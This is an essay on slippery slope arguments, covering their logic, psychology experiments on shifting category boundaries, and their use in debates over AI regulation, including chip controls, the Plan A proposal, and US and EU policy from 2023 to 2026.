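# Slippery slope arguments in debates over AI regulation and AI capabilities

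## What is a slippery slope argument, and when is it sound?

A slippery slope argument is an argument against an action that may be harmless, or even good, on the grounds that it would make a much worse outcome likely. The action is called the first step (A), and the worse outcome is called the feared outcome (B). People make such arguments about abortion, euthanasia, free speech and surveillance. In debates over artificial intelligence, they make one about regulation and another about the growth of capabilities.

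In a familiar example from American politics, some voters who would not mind a law requiring owners to register their guns (A) oppose it anyway because they expect it to help a later government confiscate the guns (B). The law professor Volokh (2003) discusses this case at length in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*. He defines a slippery slope as any situation in which A, which you may like, materially raises the probability that other people will bring about B, which you oppose. On this definition, A need not make B certain, or even probable, and B need not be a more extreme version of A.

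In *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, the economists Rizzo and Whitman list three parts of the argument: an acceptable first decision, a clearly unacceptable later one, and a process, or mechanism, by which making the first raises the likelihood of the second. They also distinguish the argument from the slide it predicts. People who believe the argument may reject the first decision, and then no slide occurs. The absence of a slide can therefore mean either that the warning was wrong or that people heeded it.

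### Causes, precedents and vague boundaries

A causal slippery slope argument is a forecast that A will set off events that end in B. Rizzo and Whitman give the example of price controls. A ceiling on a retail price leads suppliers to produce less. Consumers then face shortages and vote for further controls, this time on the prices suppliers pay for their inputs.

In the precedent version, accepting A means accepting some principle, and if that principle also covers B, we no longer have a reason to refuse B. John Keown argues this way against voluntary euthanasia. He holds that a doctor who agrees to end a patient's life at the patient's request has already judged that the patient would be better off dead, and that this judgment would apply equally to patients who cannot make a request. *Slippery Slope Arguments*, a survey article in Philosophy Compass, includes Keown's case and adds that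 if no relevant difference separates A from B, one may conclude either that A is wrong or that B is acceptable.

A third version relies on vagueness and is modeled on the ancient paradox of the heap. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn a non-heap into a heap, so it appears to follow that a million grains are not a heap either. Rizzo and Whitman show how judges could reason their way down such a slope. They place cases on a scale from 0, the clearest case against taking some action, to 1, the clearest case for it, and suppose that judges treat two cases alike when they differ by less than 0.1. The judges act in a case at 0.95, then in a similar case at 0.90, then at 0.85 and so on, until they act at 0.10, where they plainly should not. They wrongly assume that similarity carries over from each case to the next, but x may be quite unlike z even if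 x resembles y and y resembles z.

The heap argument is invalid as a proof that A and B are morally the same, and the Philosophy Compass survey reports wide agreement on this. A speed limit of 28 or 32 miles per hour might save as many lives as one of 30, so the exact figure is arbitrary, but some speeds are still safer than others. The argument can still be right as a prediction about judges who follow precedent and have little time.

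Douglas Walton, a theorist of argumentation, distinguished these same types and added a fourth that combines them. Most slippery slope arguments in public life mix the types. *Slippery Slopes Revisited* (Hinton 2020) excludes the causal version, on the grounds that a true slippery slope must commit a person to the later steps, or at least leave them unable to oppose those steps rationally. It classes a mere chain of bad effects as an ordinary argument from consequences. This dispute is about classification, and a voter deciding on A has the same reason to care about B whichever label the argument gets.

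### Why textbooks call it a fallacy

Most critical thinking textbooks class the form as a fallacy, as Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *The Slippery Slope Argument*, observe. B does not follow logically from A, and a legislature that registers guns remains free to vote against confiscating them. Rizzo and Whitman set out three objections in this spirit:

- The argument treats future decision-makers as automata who cannot refuse B when the time comes.
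- If A really does lead to B, then A was never attractive, and it is odd that anyone should feel tempted by it.
- Whoever eventually chooses B will think it desirable, and the argument assumes without justification that today's judgment is the better one.

Volokh answers the charge about automata by pointing out that different people make the two decisions. Someone who favors registration and opposes confiscation will have only one vote when confiscation comes up. The voter therefore has to ask whether other citizens, judges and legislators are likely to stop at the line between A and B, not just whether the line exists. The objection about temptation holds for a person who can foresee the whole chain of consequences, but few voters can, and Rizzo and Whitman themselves make an exception for people who are ignorant of the chain. The objection about future judgment has more force. The philosopher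 Thomas Douglas argued that if later generations will accept B, that is some evidence that B is acceptable. But according to the Philosophy Compass survey, many slippery slope arguments express the fear that people who already disagree with us will get their way, which involves no such change of values.

Walton, too, regarded slippery slope arguments as practical arguments about likely consequences, which should not be judged as formal proofs. That seems right, since people distinguish good weather forecasts from bad ones even though a forecast does not follow logically from today's pressure readings.

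The philosopher David Enoch objected to slippery slope arguments with one of his own. He argued that people are poor at telling good ones from bad ones, so using the good ones will lead to more bad ones. *Evaluating the Meta-Slope* (Corner and Hahn, 2007) is about this objection. The evidence is somewhat against it. Corner and colleagues gave 60 psychology students arguments on four topics, including identity cards and euthanasia, and varied how probable and how harmful the predicted outcome was. The students found the arguments more convincing when the outcome was more probable, and also when it was more harmful. They could tell strong arguments from weak ones, at least when a short text laid out the relevant facts.

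### How A can make B more likely

Volokh starts with a situation in which the first step doesn't lead to the second. Suppose 30% of voters want no police cameras on the streets, 40% want simple cameras, and 30% want cameras with face recognition and permanent archives. Suppose also that voters at either end prefer simple cameras to the opposite extreme. The moderates can then vote with the enthusiasts to install cameras, and later with the opponents to block face recognition. Volokh's mechanisms are ways in which such a compromise can fail.

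On a cost-lowering slope, A makes B cheaper to carry out. In a second version of the camera example, 60% of the public likes the full system, 20% wants only simple cameras, and 20% wants none. In each of the two groups that like cameras, 30% oppose them because of the price. A direct vote on the full system therefore fails with 42%, while simple cameras pass with 56%. A few years later the cameras are already installed, so price is no longer an objection, and the full system wins with 60% even though nobody has changed their mind about surveillance. A gun register could make confiscation easier in the same way, because the police could use it to decide which houses to search and it may supply the legal grounds for a warrant. Volokh notes that confiscation followed registration in England, New York City and Australia, though he concedes that no one can be sure the registers helped to cause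 it.

An enforcement-need slope begins when people evade A, or when A is hard to enforce, and others then adopt B to make A work. Volokh imagines a country where marijuana is legal and changing the law takes 55% of the vote. A strictly enforced ban would get only 50%, but a leniently enforced one gets 60% and passes. A group with 20% of the vote would rather have kept marijuana legal, but it dislikes a law that people flout even more than a strict one. With the group's support, strict enforcement now gets 60%. A return to legal marijuana would get only 50%, so the country is stuck with a policy it would have rejected at the outset. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Enforcement Need Slippery Slopes*, a later serialization of the article, gives William Howard Taft as a real example. Taft opposed Prohibition as nearly impossible to enforce, but once it was law he upheld harsh enforcement measures, including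 warrantless wiretaps.

A compromise can also collapse because it is difficult to administer. American free speech law makes an exception for obscenity, so judges must decide work by work what is obscene. The Supreme Court once came within one vote of abolishing the exception, partly because the test was so hard to apply. Concern for equal treatment can also undermine a compromise. Some voters who would prefer no school vouchers at all would still rather extend vouchers to religious schools than have a scheme that excludes them.

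The first step can also change attitudes, because people treat the existing law as evidence of what is right. Someone who knows nothing about the drug peyote may reasonably infer from its illegality that it is dangerous. In 1979 the Supreme Court allowed the police to record, without a warrant, the numbers a telephone user dialed. When Congress debated similar tracking of internet use in 2001, the two sides argued over how closely it resembled the telephone case, and few people asked whether the telephone ruling had been correct. Volokh conjectures that the effect is strongest where the public has no firm opinion, finds the subject complicated and trusts the institution that made the rule. A slope can also form without persuasion, when voters ignore each of a series of small changes because none seems worth their time.

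A shifts political power when it enlarges or shrinks a group with a stake in B. If Congress legalized marijuana sales but kept a ban on advertising, it would create an industry with the money and the motive to lobby against the ban. A change in the group's size can also be enough on its own. Suppose half the public owns guns and opposes a handgun ban by 80% to 20%, while the other half favors it by 75% to 25%. The ban then has 47.5% support. If costly training requirements gradually reduce gun owners to 40% of the public, support rises to 53%, even though opinion within each group has not changed.

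Political momentum comes from how strong a movement appears to be. Legislators do not know how many votes they will lose by taking a position, so they treat recent victories as a clue. After the House of Representatives passed the Brady Bill, a gun control measure, in 1991, Representative Charles Schumer said the National Rifle Association's "stranglehold" on Congress was broken. A legislator who believed him had less reason to fear voting for the next gun restriction.

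These examples show that slides are possible among ordinary voters who reason fairly well, but not how often they happen, since Volokh chose the percentages to illustrate the mechanisms. He calls for historical and statistical research to fill that gap. Of the routes he lists from gun registration to confiscation, he finds only two fairly plausible, that registration would make searches cheaper and that it would make warrants easier to get.

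### Experiments on shifting boundaries

Psychologists have tested part of this in the laboratory. Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2011), in *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument*, proposed that slippery slopes can occur because everyday categories lack fixed boundaries. When someone in authority puts a borderline case in a category, the boundary moves outward, and the next case along seems to belong there too.

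In the basic design, which Corner and colleagues had already described in 2006, students read that the Finnish government protects areas with an unusually high number of large animal species. Areas with 114 and 149 species had failed to qualify, and areas with 224 and 259 had qualified. One group also learned that an area with 194 species had qualified, and another group learned the same of an area with 218. The students then classified a new area with 179 species. In the first group, 11 of 15 students put it in the protected category, and in the second, none of 15 did. Separate groups rated a slippery slope argument that protecting the area with 194 or 218 species would lead to protecting the one with 179. They found the argument more convincing when the two areas were closer in number of species (an average rating of 4, against 2.6).

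*The Bayesian Approach to Informal Argumentation* (Corner, 2008) reports two follow-ups. In one, 40 students classified the area with 179 species after seeing the 218 case, then again after seeing the 194 case. A significant number switched to protecting it, and by the end half were in favor. In the other, which used crimes instead of animal counts, 52 students judged an argument that putting one kind of assault in the category with shorter sentences would lead to the same treatment for assault with a gun. They rated the argument 5.0 out of 10 when the first crime was assault with a knife and 2.7 when it was assault without a weapon. The 2011 paper adds that students who were more confident in their classifications tended to find the corresponding arguments stronger.

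So accepting one case can shift the boundary for the next, and people take this into account when they judge an argument. These findings are limited evidence about politics, because the clearest results concern counts of animals, about which the students had no moral convictions, and the experiments recorded classifications and ratings, not votes. According to the Philosophy Compass survey, a slide becomes more likely the more alike A and B appear, but if B is bad and A closely resembles it, A is probably objectionable in itself, and its opponents ought to say so directly. Anderson et al. (2025), in *And the next thing you know*, count only a few lines of empirical research on the subject.

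### When the fear of B justifies refusing A

Even when a majority thinks A is a good policy, it may fail because enough of its natural supporters fear that it will lead to B. Volokh calls this the slippery slope inefficiency, and his remedies all make B harder to reach. A limited constitutional right to own guns would let gun owners accept a register without fearing confiscation, provided they trust the courts. A government could deliberately buy cameras that don't work with face recognition. Legislators could introduce a new gun control while relaxing an old one, so that neither side gains momentum.

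Where no such remedy exists, people have to weigh the risk. Volokh divides the problem into how much one likes A, how much one dislikes B, and how likely A is to lead others to B. Ordinary expected-value reasoning turns these into a test. Call the chance of B if A is taken, minus the chance of B if A is not taken, the added probability. Fear of B is a sufficient reason to oppose A only if

added probability × harm of B > benefit of A.

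Suppose that A has a benefit of 8 and B a harm of 100, in the same units, and that B has a 25% chance of happening if A goes ahead. Whether A is worth doing then depends only on how likely B is without A.

| Chance of B with A | Chance of B without A | Added probability | Expected added harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5% | 20 points | 20 | A fails, since 20 exceeds 8 |
| 25% | 20% | 5 points | 5 | A passes, since 5 is less than 8 |
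| 25% | 30% | −5 points | −5 | A protects against B |

People who make slippery slope arguments usually give only the figure in the first column. The case in the last row can also happen. Volokh points out that refusing A may itself bring about B, for instance when voters get angry at what they see as obstinacy and demand something harsher. The size of the harm also matters. If B had a harm of 10,000, an added probability of less than a tenth of a percentage point would be enough to make A a bad choice. A small mistake about whether A raises or lowers the chance of B would then reverse the verdict.

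A separate error is to assume that a chain of several links from A to B is likely to hold because each link is likely. If there are four links, and each is 80% likely given the ones before, the chance that all four hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. B may also come about in other ways, with or without A, so the probability of this one chain is not enough to work out how much A raises the probability of B.

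The strength of a slippery slope argument that A will lead to B depends partly on whether its proponent can name a mechanism, such as a register that gives the police a list of addresses. Others can then check the claim. Without a mechanism, the argument is only a metaphor. Its strength also depends on how likely B is without A. If powerful groups are already pressing for B and do not need A to achieve it, A may add little to the probability of B.

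A stopping point is a line between A and B where people could stop and would have reason to. It need not be a natural boundary, as speed limits show, but people must be willing to defend it. On Volokh's enforcement-need slope, the lenient ban was a clear stopping point, but it did not last because too few voters preferred it to both alternatives.

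## Why would modest AI rules lead to heavy government control?

Slippery slope arguments against AI regulation usually start with a small rule, such as a limit on what chatbots may produce or a requirement to register large models. The feared outcome is censorship, state control of the industry or mass surveillance. The proposed path from the rule to that outcome differs between arguments, so each has to be assessed separately.

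### Limits on AI output

Marc Andreessen argued in a 2023 essay for his venture capital firm, a16z, that any framework for restricting what AI systems produce, even one that covers only "egregiously terrible content", would lead to a system in which officials and activists decide what AI may generate. He calls the slippery slope "not a fallacy, it's an inevitability", and cites social media as evidence. He writes that once platforms had a framework for removing hate speech and obvious falsehoods, government agencies, pressure groups and other organizations spent a decade demanding that they remove more and more content.

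In Volokh's terms, this is mainly political momentum. When a company gives in to one group, other groups see this and make their own demands. The framework may also create its own supporters, because moderators and outside experts have a professional interest in its growth.

Andreessen also argues that people who profit from a regulation usually win out over those who sincerely believe in it. Economists call the two groups bootleggers and Baptists, after the bootleggers who profited from Prohibition and the Baptists who sincerely wanted to ban alcohol. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Supporters presented it as a cure for banks that were "too big to fail", but the same banks grew much larger after it passed. In this version of the argument, B is a cartel of AI companies that regulation protects from competition. But the banks might have grown as much without the law, so their growth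 is not a measure of how much the law contributed.

The slide would also be inevitable only if nobody ever pushed back successfully, and on social media some people did. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, he restored many banned accounts and cut the moderation staff. In January 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would end its fact-checking program in the United States and loosen its rules on hateful conduct. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described the 2024 election as a cultural tipping point in favor of free speech. Rules can evidently loosen as well as tighten, and if companies respond to whichever side has won recently, they will relax their rules when the other side wins.

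This is only partly reassuring, because Meta was dropping a company policy, which is easier than repealing a law. The European Union and Britain kept their new statutes on online content. Meta also made its announcement two weeks before a new president took office, so someone who fears political control over speech may see it as a company adjusting to a different government.

Andreessen also concedes that every country bans some content and that any platform for speech will have some restrictions. If some restrictions are unavoidable and always lead to broad censorship, nobody can prevent that censorship by refusing the restrictions, so the argument can't guide policy. It becomes useful if it is about which kinds of restriction lead to broad censorship. An open-ended duty to prevent harm has no stopping point, unlike a short list of banned outputs that a legislature writes and courts interpret.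 Andreessen also expects AI to become the "control layer for everything in the world", which would make censorship of AI worse than censorship of social media. That is a reason to care about even a small increase in the probability of censorship, but it does not show how large the increase is.

### Registers and reports

AI regulation could stop at rules about how developers work, before reaching rules about what they may do. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) call the first kind process regulation and the second kind substantive regulation. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Casper and his colleagues argue that scientific uncertainty about AI can justify postponing substantive rules but is a reason to adopt process rules now, because process rules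 produce the missing evidence.

Casper and colleagues list 15 objectives of this kind. Governments would set up research institutes and protect whistleblowers. Developers of the most advanced systems would register them, assess their risks, allow outside assessments and report serious incidents. They would also document how much computing power they use, who provides it, where it is, and whether they have procedures for shutting their systems down. The public would see redacted versions of these documents, and the authorities would see the full versions. Casper and colleagues consider the downside of using a compute threshold to trigger registration practically negligible, because at worst some companies would do more paperwork than regulators intended.

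They anticipate the objection that this is "a slippery slope toward overreach". They grant that regulatory creep is real and can harm the industry, but reply that any later rule would come from human decision-makers acting on evidence. If process rules lead to substantive ones, they argue, it will be because policymakers found the information persuasive, and a democratic society should not need protection from information about the products it uses.

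This is a good answer to one mechanism, in which A changes people's minds. If a register reveals a danger and legislators respond to it, the register has worked as intended. But on a cost-lowering slope, nobody has to change their mind. Suppose officials value control over certain models at 10, but finding the models and enforcing an order would cost 12, so they leave the models alone. If a register cuts the cost to 7, they take control without having learned anything new about the risks. They may also be different officials from the ones who created the register, with aims unrelated to safety.

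The size of this effect depends on what the government could find out anyway. A gun register contains the addresses of millions of owners, which the police could hardly collect any other way. There are few frontier AI developers, and their computers are easy to spot. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *Introducing Plan A*, notes that most AI chips are in giant data centers that use entire power plants' worth of electricity, and that manufacturers' customer records would reveal most of the rest. A list of locations would therefore save a determined government little effort. Details of unreleased models and shutdown procedures are harder to obtain from outside, so collecting them would do more to make control easier.

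Casper and colleagues thus do not rebut the cost-lowering argument, though the mechanism looks weak for most of their 15 objectives. Legislators could weaken it further by making B harder when they adopt A, as Volokh suggests for guns. For example, they could bar agencies from using the register for other purposes without a court order.

The penalty for breaking a paperwork rule can also make the rule work as a license. If a developer may not release a model until it has filed a risk assessment, and an official can reject the assessment as inadequate, then the official decides which models reach the public.

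### Chip controls and Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* goes much further than a register. The group, which is known for its forecasts, recommends that the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than humans in every way, until 2040. When Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) announced the plan in July, they called it "the least bad plan we currently know of". Its main controls are these:

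- Chip factories, chip buyers and data centers would register with the government and accept inspections. Buyers would need permission to resell chips.
- Data centers that train AI would publish basic facts about their work and prove that they run the code they claim to run.
- Chips would eventually carry software that lets either the United States or China halt them remotely.
- After 2030, companies could no longer train new open-weight models, which are models that anyone can download and run.

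According to a summary by Rodriguez and Cox, each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked, with no single world regulator, and the checking would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of a new data center.

Many readers saw the beginnings of a surveillance state in Plan A. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the writer Ramez Naam, who accepted that the plan's creators mean to prevent authoritarianism but called their proposals "a recipe for authoritarianism."

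Alexander, who wrote some of the text of Plan A, answered in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026). He separates the direct effects of a rule from the effects of enforcing it. A ban on cocaine directly stops people from getting cocaine, but enforcing it also led to no-knock raids, street searches and drug cartels. He expects chip rules to work more like American rules on controlled medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies register and submit to inspections, and pharmacies enter each sale in a database that doctors can consult. These rules annoy doctors and patients and sometimes contribute to shortages, but a month's supply of Xanax costs $14, and most people never notice the rules. He estimates that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th percentile of American industries to about the 95th in how annoying its regulations are.

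Both of his examples are drug laws, and much depends on which drug chip controls would resemble. Xanax is made legally in a small number of factories, while cocaine comes from hidden producers and the police have to look for it among the population. AI chips are now much more like Xanax, since only a few companies can make them. They would become more like cocaine if people could train dangerous models on ordinary devices.

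Plan A's provision for that possibility is a good example of an enforcement-need slope. For now, phones and laptops are poor substitutes for AI chips. A single H100, an advanced AI chip, costs about $40,000, and hundreds of small chips together perform far worse than their combined computing power suggests. The largest training run on scattered computers reached about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model, and even that run used AI chips. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers. Alexander thinks even the Chinese government could not secretly assemble that many.

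The share of devices needed falls as the world makes more of them. If the total computing power of consumer devices doubled, the same training run would need 2.5% to 5% of them, and if it grew tenfold, 0.5% to 1%. Governments would then have to either let people evade the chip rules or extend the rules to consumer hardware. Plan A predicts that they would extend the rules. If production seemed on track to reach about twice its current level, governments might cap it and let manufacturers trade permits, require chips that cannot train AI, or do both.

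Alexander suggests that Plan A could perhaps do without limits on consumer hardware if AI causes no economic boom. But he also writes that production would double by the mid-2030s at its current rate of growth, and the plan runs until 2040. Anyone deciding whether to support the plan should therefore assume that it will probably include these limits.

Those limits would still fall well short of a surveillance state. A cap or a design rule applies to manufacturers, so nobody would need a license for a laptop or have one inspected. Regulation could workably stop there as long as the restricted chips stay restricted. If owners learned to unlock them, governments would have a reason to monitor devices in use. Better training methods would create the same pressure, because they reduce the amount of hardware a dangerous model needs. Alexander acknowledges that halting such progress entirely "could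 require authoritarian-seeming interventions", which is one reason he wants the plan to achieve its aims within a decade or two. But the governments of the late 2030s would have to choose to end the controls rather than tighten them, and they would be least likely to end them if AI still looked dangerous.

Plan A could also lead to surveillance more directly, by making it easier. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) argues that the proposed taps on data centers would let governments read almost anything people ask an AI system or have it do. The plan sets aside some computing power for consumer services that keep no record of users' queries. According to the paper, this protection would cover the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips worldwide. Another 100 million would get a weaker, probabilistic version, and 100 billion would have none. The paper calls the protection "completely detachable"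 because a government could keep the taps and drop the privacy rules.

In a reply below the post, one of the plan's creators conceded that the two countries could begin with Plan A and then switch to a more authoritarian version, but asked whether the same was true of every other plan. The creator also offered to drop the open-weight ban and extend the privacy protection. The question is fair, because only the added probability of surveillance counts against Plan A, and governments may well gain surveillance powers without it.

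Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, raised a similar objection to Plan A. He wrote that it "hands to the state the very structures needed for deep repression and control", and that its inspections would detect countries that break the deal but would not prevent governments from abusing it. The AI Futures Project's *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026) quotes him and replies that an American president can already commandeer a company under the Defense Production Act or cut off its revenue with export controls, and that the government can already see into data centers. It adds that the plan's taps would let the public and other countries see as much. This reply makes it more plausible that heavy government control is likely even without the plan, but the plan would still make such control easier to impose. An order against one company takes time, and the company can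 challenge it in court. A permanent tap in every data center would remove much of that difficulty.

How much power a remote halt concentrates also depends on its design. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks critics overlook how much pause mechanisms differ. Under Plan A, a country that destroyed its rival's computing capacity would expect to lose its own. That threat is of little use against domestic opponents. A switch that let its owner cut off chosen people and exempt itself would concentrate power far more.

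Alexander accepts one of the critics' main points, that a less idealistic government could adopt the parts of Plan A that concentrate power, such as the ban on open-weight models, and leave out those that spread it, such as the duty to publish research. Recent American policy lends this some support. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...*, Conner (2026) noted in October that the government had not published the framework it was using. In *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework...*, Hale (2026) had reported a lawsuit over the same program a month earlier.

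Alexander also says that the Trump administration imposed five new requirements on chipmakers in January 2026, including identity checks on their customers' customers, and that hardly anyone objected. He takes this to show that critics of Plan A apply a double standard. The lack of opposition he describes also fits the slippery slope in which voters ignore each of a series of small changes.

American institutions offer some protection against this slide. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* (2026) notes that Congress controls legislation and spending, courts hear constitutional claims, states influence energy and construction, and treaties need the Senate's consent. The paper uses these points to argue that Plan A is politically unrealistic, but the same institutions could also resist a slide from Plan A to something worse. They would be less dependable after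 a crisis severe enough to overcome their resistance to Plan A.

### Indefinite pauses and delayed rules

Some people propose a temporary halt to AI development instead of a lasting system of controls. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Matthew Barnett warned that such a pause might never end. He thought an indefinite pause would be much worse than a brief one and probably harmful on balance. He also thought that effective altruists, members of a movement to do good as efficiently as possible, could make an indefinite pause more likely by campaigning for a pause without specifying what kind. He put the probability of a more precisely defined version of this outcome at between 10% and 50%. Even if it were 50%, the case against campaigning would depend on how much of that probability the campaign added.

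Barnett divides past moratoriums into those that ended quickly and those that lawmakers later turned into indefinite bans. The first group includes the 1974 voluntary moratorium on recombinant DNA research and the 2014 moratorium on gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. Barnett's examples show that both outcomes are possible, but not how often each occurs.

People often cite nuclear power as an industry that regulation stopped without a formal ban. Alexander (2023), in *Pause For Thought*, wrote that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, created in 1975, had prevented any nuclear plant from being built in the United States until 2023. This is too strong, since dozens of reactors entered service after 1975, most of them begun earlier. New orders did largely stop, but high construction costs and slower growth in electricity demand also contributed.

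International agreements often have the opposite problem of ending too easily. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander's main worry about going too slowly is that the deal would collapse. The New START treaty on nuclear weapons expired in 2026 after Russia had suspended its participation, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was fully in effect for barely two years. One party can end a treaty by leaving, but repealing a domestic ban takes a majority. Barnett's warning therefore applies more to a national ban than to a deal between rivals.

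Others argue that waiting is the greater danger. In October 2024 Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, argued for adopting narrow rules soon because delay could lead to badly designed rules written in haste. McGuire, of the think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, makes a related argument in *The Coming AI Backlash*. He expects AI's disruptions to produce political pressure that the present lack of regulation "cannot withstand", and he thinks there is little time left to design good policy in advance. If so, refusing modest rules (A) makes heavy government control (B) more likely, and the probability that A adds to B is negative. Events in 2026 give this some plausibility. Alexander recounts that the US government, with few rules in place, temporarily banned one of Anthropic's models. Wright's *Trump Admin Has the Concept of a Plan for AI Safety Rules* (2026) reports that by August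 officials had drafted a framework that could limit the public availability of other models.

Early rules can change both the chance of a disaster and how governments respond to one. Suppose that harsh control follows only from a disaster, that a disaster has a 30% chance without early rules, and that governments then impose harsh control half the time. The overall chance of harsh control is 15%. Now suppose that early rules cut the chance of a disaster to 20%, but that the new agency's powers make harsh control easier to impose after one, raising its chance to 60%. The overall chance of harsh control falls to 12%. If the rules cut the chance of a disaster only to 27%, the overall chance is about 16%, slightly higher than without early rules. Early rules could also make governments less likely to overreact, by giving them a tested law to amend. The argument for acting early is therefore strongest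 for rules that do a lot to prevent disasters and give the government few new powers.

Buterin proposes a compromise in which the two sides agree now on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25%, and become more open to a slowdown or pause only if enough of those signs appear. People who expect no catastrophe could accept this because they think that will never happen. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honor the agreement, because people have already rushed past several developments they once considered obvious red lines.

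## Has AI regulation tightened step by step so far?

If modest AI rules lead to heavy government control, the rules should have become stricter since 2023, and the early ones should have helped cause the later ones. The record is mixed. In 2024 and 2025, American and European officials often dropped, narrowed or tried to delay AI rules. The US government took more control over AI companies in 2026, but mainly by using trade powers it already had.

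| Date | Measure | Type | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | US reporting rule for large models | Executive order | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| August 2024 | EU AI Act | Law | Applies in stages; the European Commission proposed delaying parts of it in November 2025 |
| September 2024 | California's SB 1047 | Bill | The governor vetoed it |
| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | Law | Took effect in January 2026 |
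| January 2026 | US conditions on chip exports to China | Regulation | Took effect on publication |
| June 2026 | US review of unreleased models | Executive order | Voluntary for developers |
| June 2026 | US block on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export control directive | The government lifted it after 18 days |
| September 2026 | Senate draft that would let the government block models | Proposal | Not law |
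| September 2026 | Senator Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence | Proposal | Not law |
| November 2026 | Dario Amodei's principles for legislation | Proposal | Not law |

### Rules that officials dropped, narrowed or delayed

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the federal government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. This reporting rule was process regulation with a compute threshold, much like the register that Casper and his colleagues recommend. It ended because Trump won the 2024 election and revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. By then, the rule had not led to heavier controls.

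Part of the Biden policy survived, however. The Trump administration restructured Biden's AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as the Federation of American Scientists recounts, and CAISI now tests models before release. When the government wanted to review new models in 2026, it already had a body that could do some of the work, so the earlier policy slightly lowered the cost of the later one.

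In California, SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to undergo outside audits and be able to shut their models down completely. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost rather than by how people used them. A year later he signed SB 53, which consists almost entirely of rules about procedure. Large developers must publish their safety policies and report serious incidents to the state, and may not punish whistleblowers.

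SB 53 is looser than the bill Newsom vetoed but stricter than the previous law, which had no such requirements. People who fear a slippery slope can therefore count it as a step down, while others can count it as a successful stop. What it leads to matters more than how it is classified. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are similar, and OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* describes the three as "harmonized approaches" on which the federal government must now build. The state laws have thus become an argument for a further step, but OpenAI is asking for a national version of such rules, which is still far from government control of AI.

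The EU AI Act's broad substantive rules take effect in stages. The rules for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. The rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, were due to follow in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, partly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late. Under the proposal, the rules could start as late as December 2027 for most high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

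Europe may also be at the start of an enforcement-need slope. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a public store of software packages, and that whether it had to depends on how one definition is read. The institute recommends a broader reading and stronger incentives to report, though clarifying a definition would be a small change.

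### The chip rule of January 2026

Alexander cites the January 2026 chip rule as a set of new burdens that hardly anyone opposed. But the official text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), shows that the burdens came with a looser policy. The bureau had previously presumed that it would deny licenses to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China. It now considers applications case by case if the exporter meets several conditions:

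- An independent American laboratory must test samples of the chips before export.
- The buyer must check its own customers, to keep unauthorized people from using the chips remotely.
- Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the number shipped to customers in the United States.

An exporter who doesn't meet the conditions faces the same presumption of denial as before, so the rule left no exporter worse off. The bureau expected about 100 more license applications a year, because companies would have a better chance of getting a license. The lack of protest that Alexander noticed is therefore poor evidence that the public ignores creeping regulation.

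The rule could still make later controls easier to impose. Once laboratories know how to verify chips and data centers know how to screen their customers, the government could require the same for sales to other countries or at home. As of December 2026, this is only a possibility.

### The block on Claude Fable

The clearest growth in control came in June 2026. Early that month, Trump issued an executive order inviting developers to submit unreleased frontier models for government review. The review is voluntary, and the order expressly states that it should not be read as a licensing system. On June 8, *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath 2026) criticized the order for relying on broad executive discretion and bypassing ordinary rulemaking. On June 12, the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals, even those living in the United States, from using Anthropic's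 Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Anthropic found the directive so hard to apply that it shut both models down for everyone. They were offline worldwide for 18 days (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

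The voluntary review probably did little to cause the block, although the sequence looks like a slide from voluntary review (A) to government control over releases (B). Third Way's *Check Before Launch* traces the block to another company, which found a way around Fable's safeguards and alerted officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations. The government's power to restrict exports also predated the review. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, noted that some scholars had warned that officials might use export controls to cut off access to AI models, though the block still took the industry by surprise. The case fits the slippery slope argument much better if A is the export control law, because Congress gave the executive a broad power for one purpose and officials used it years later for another.

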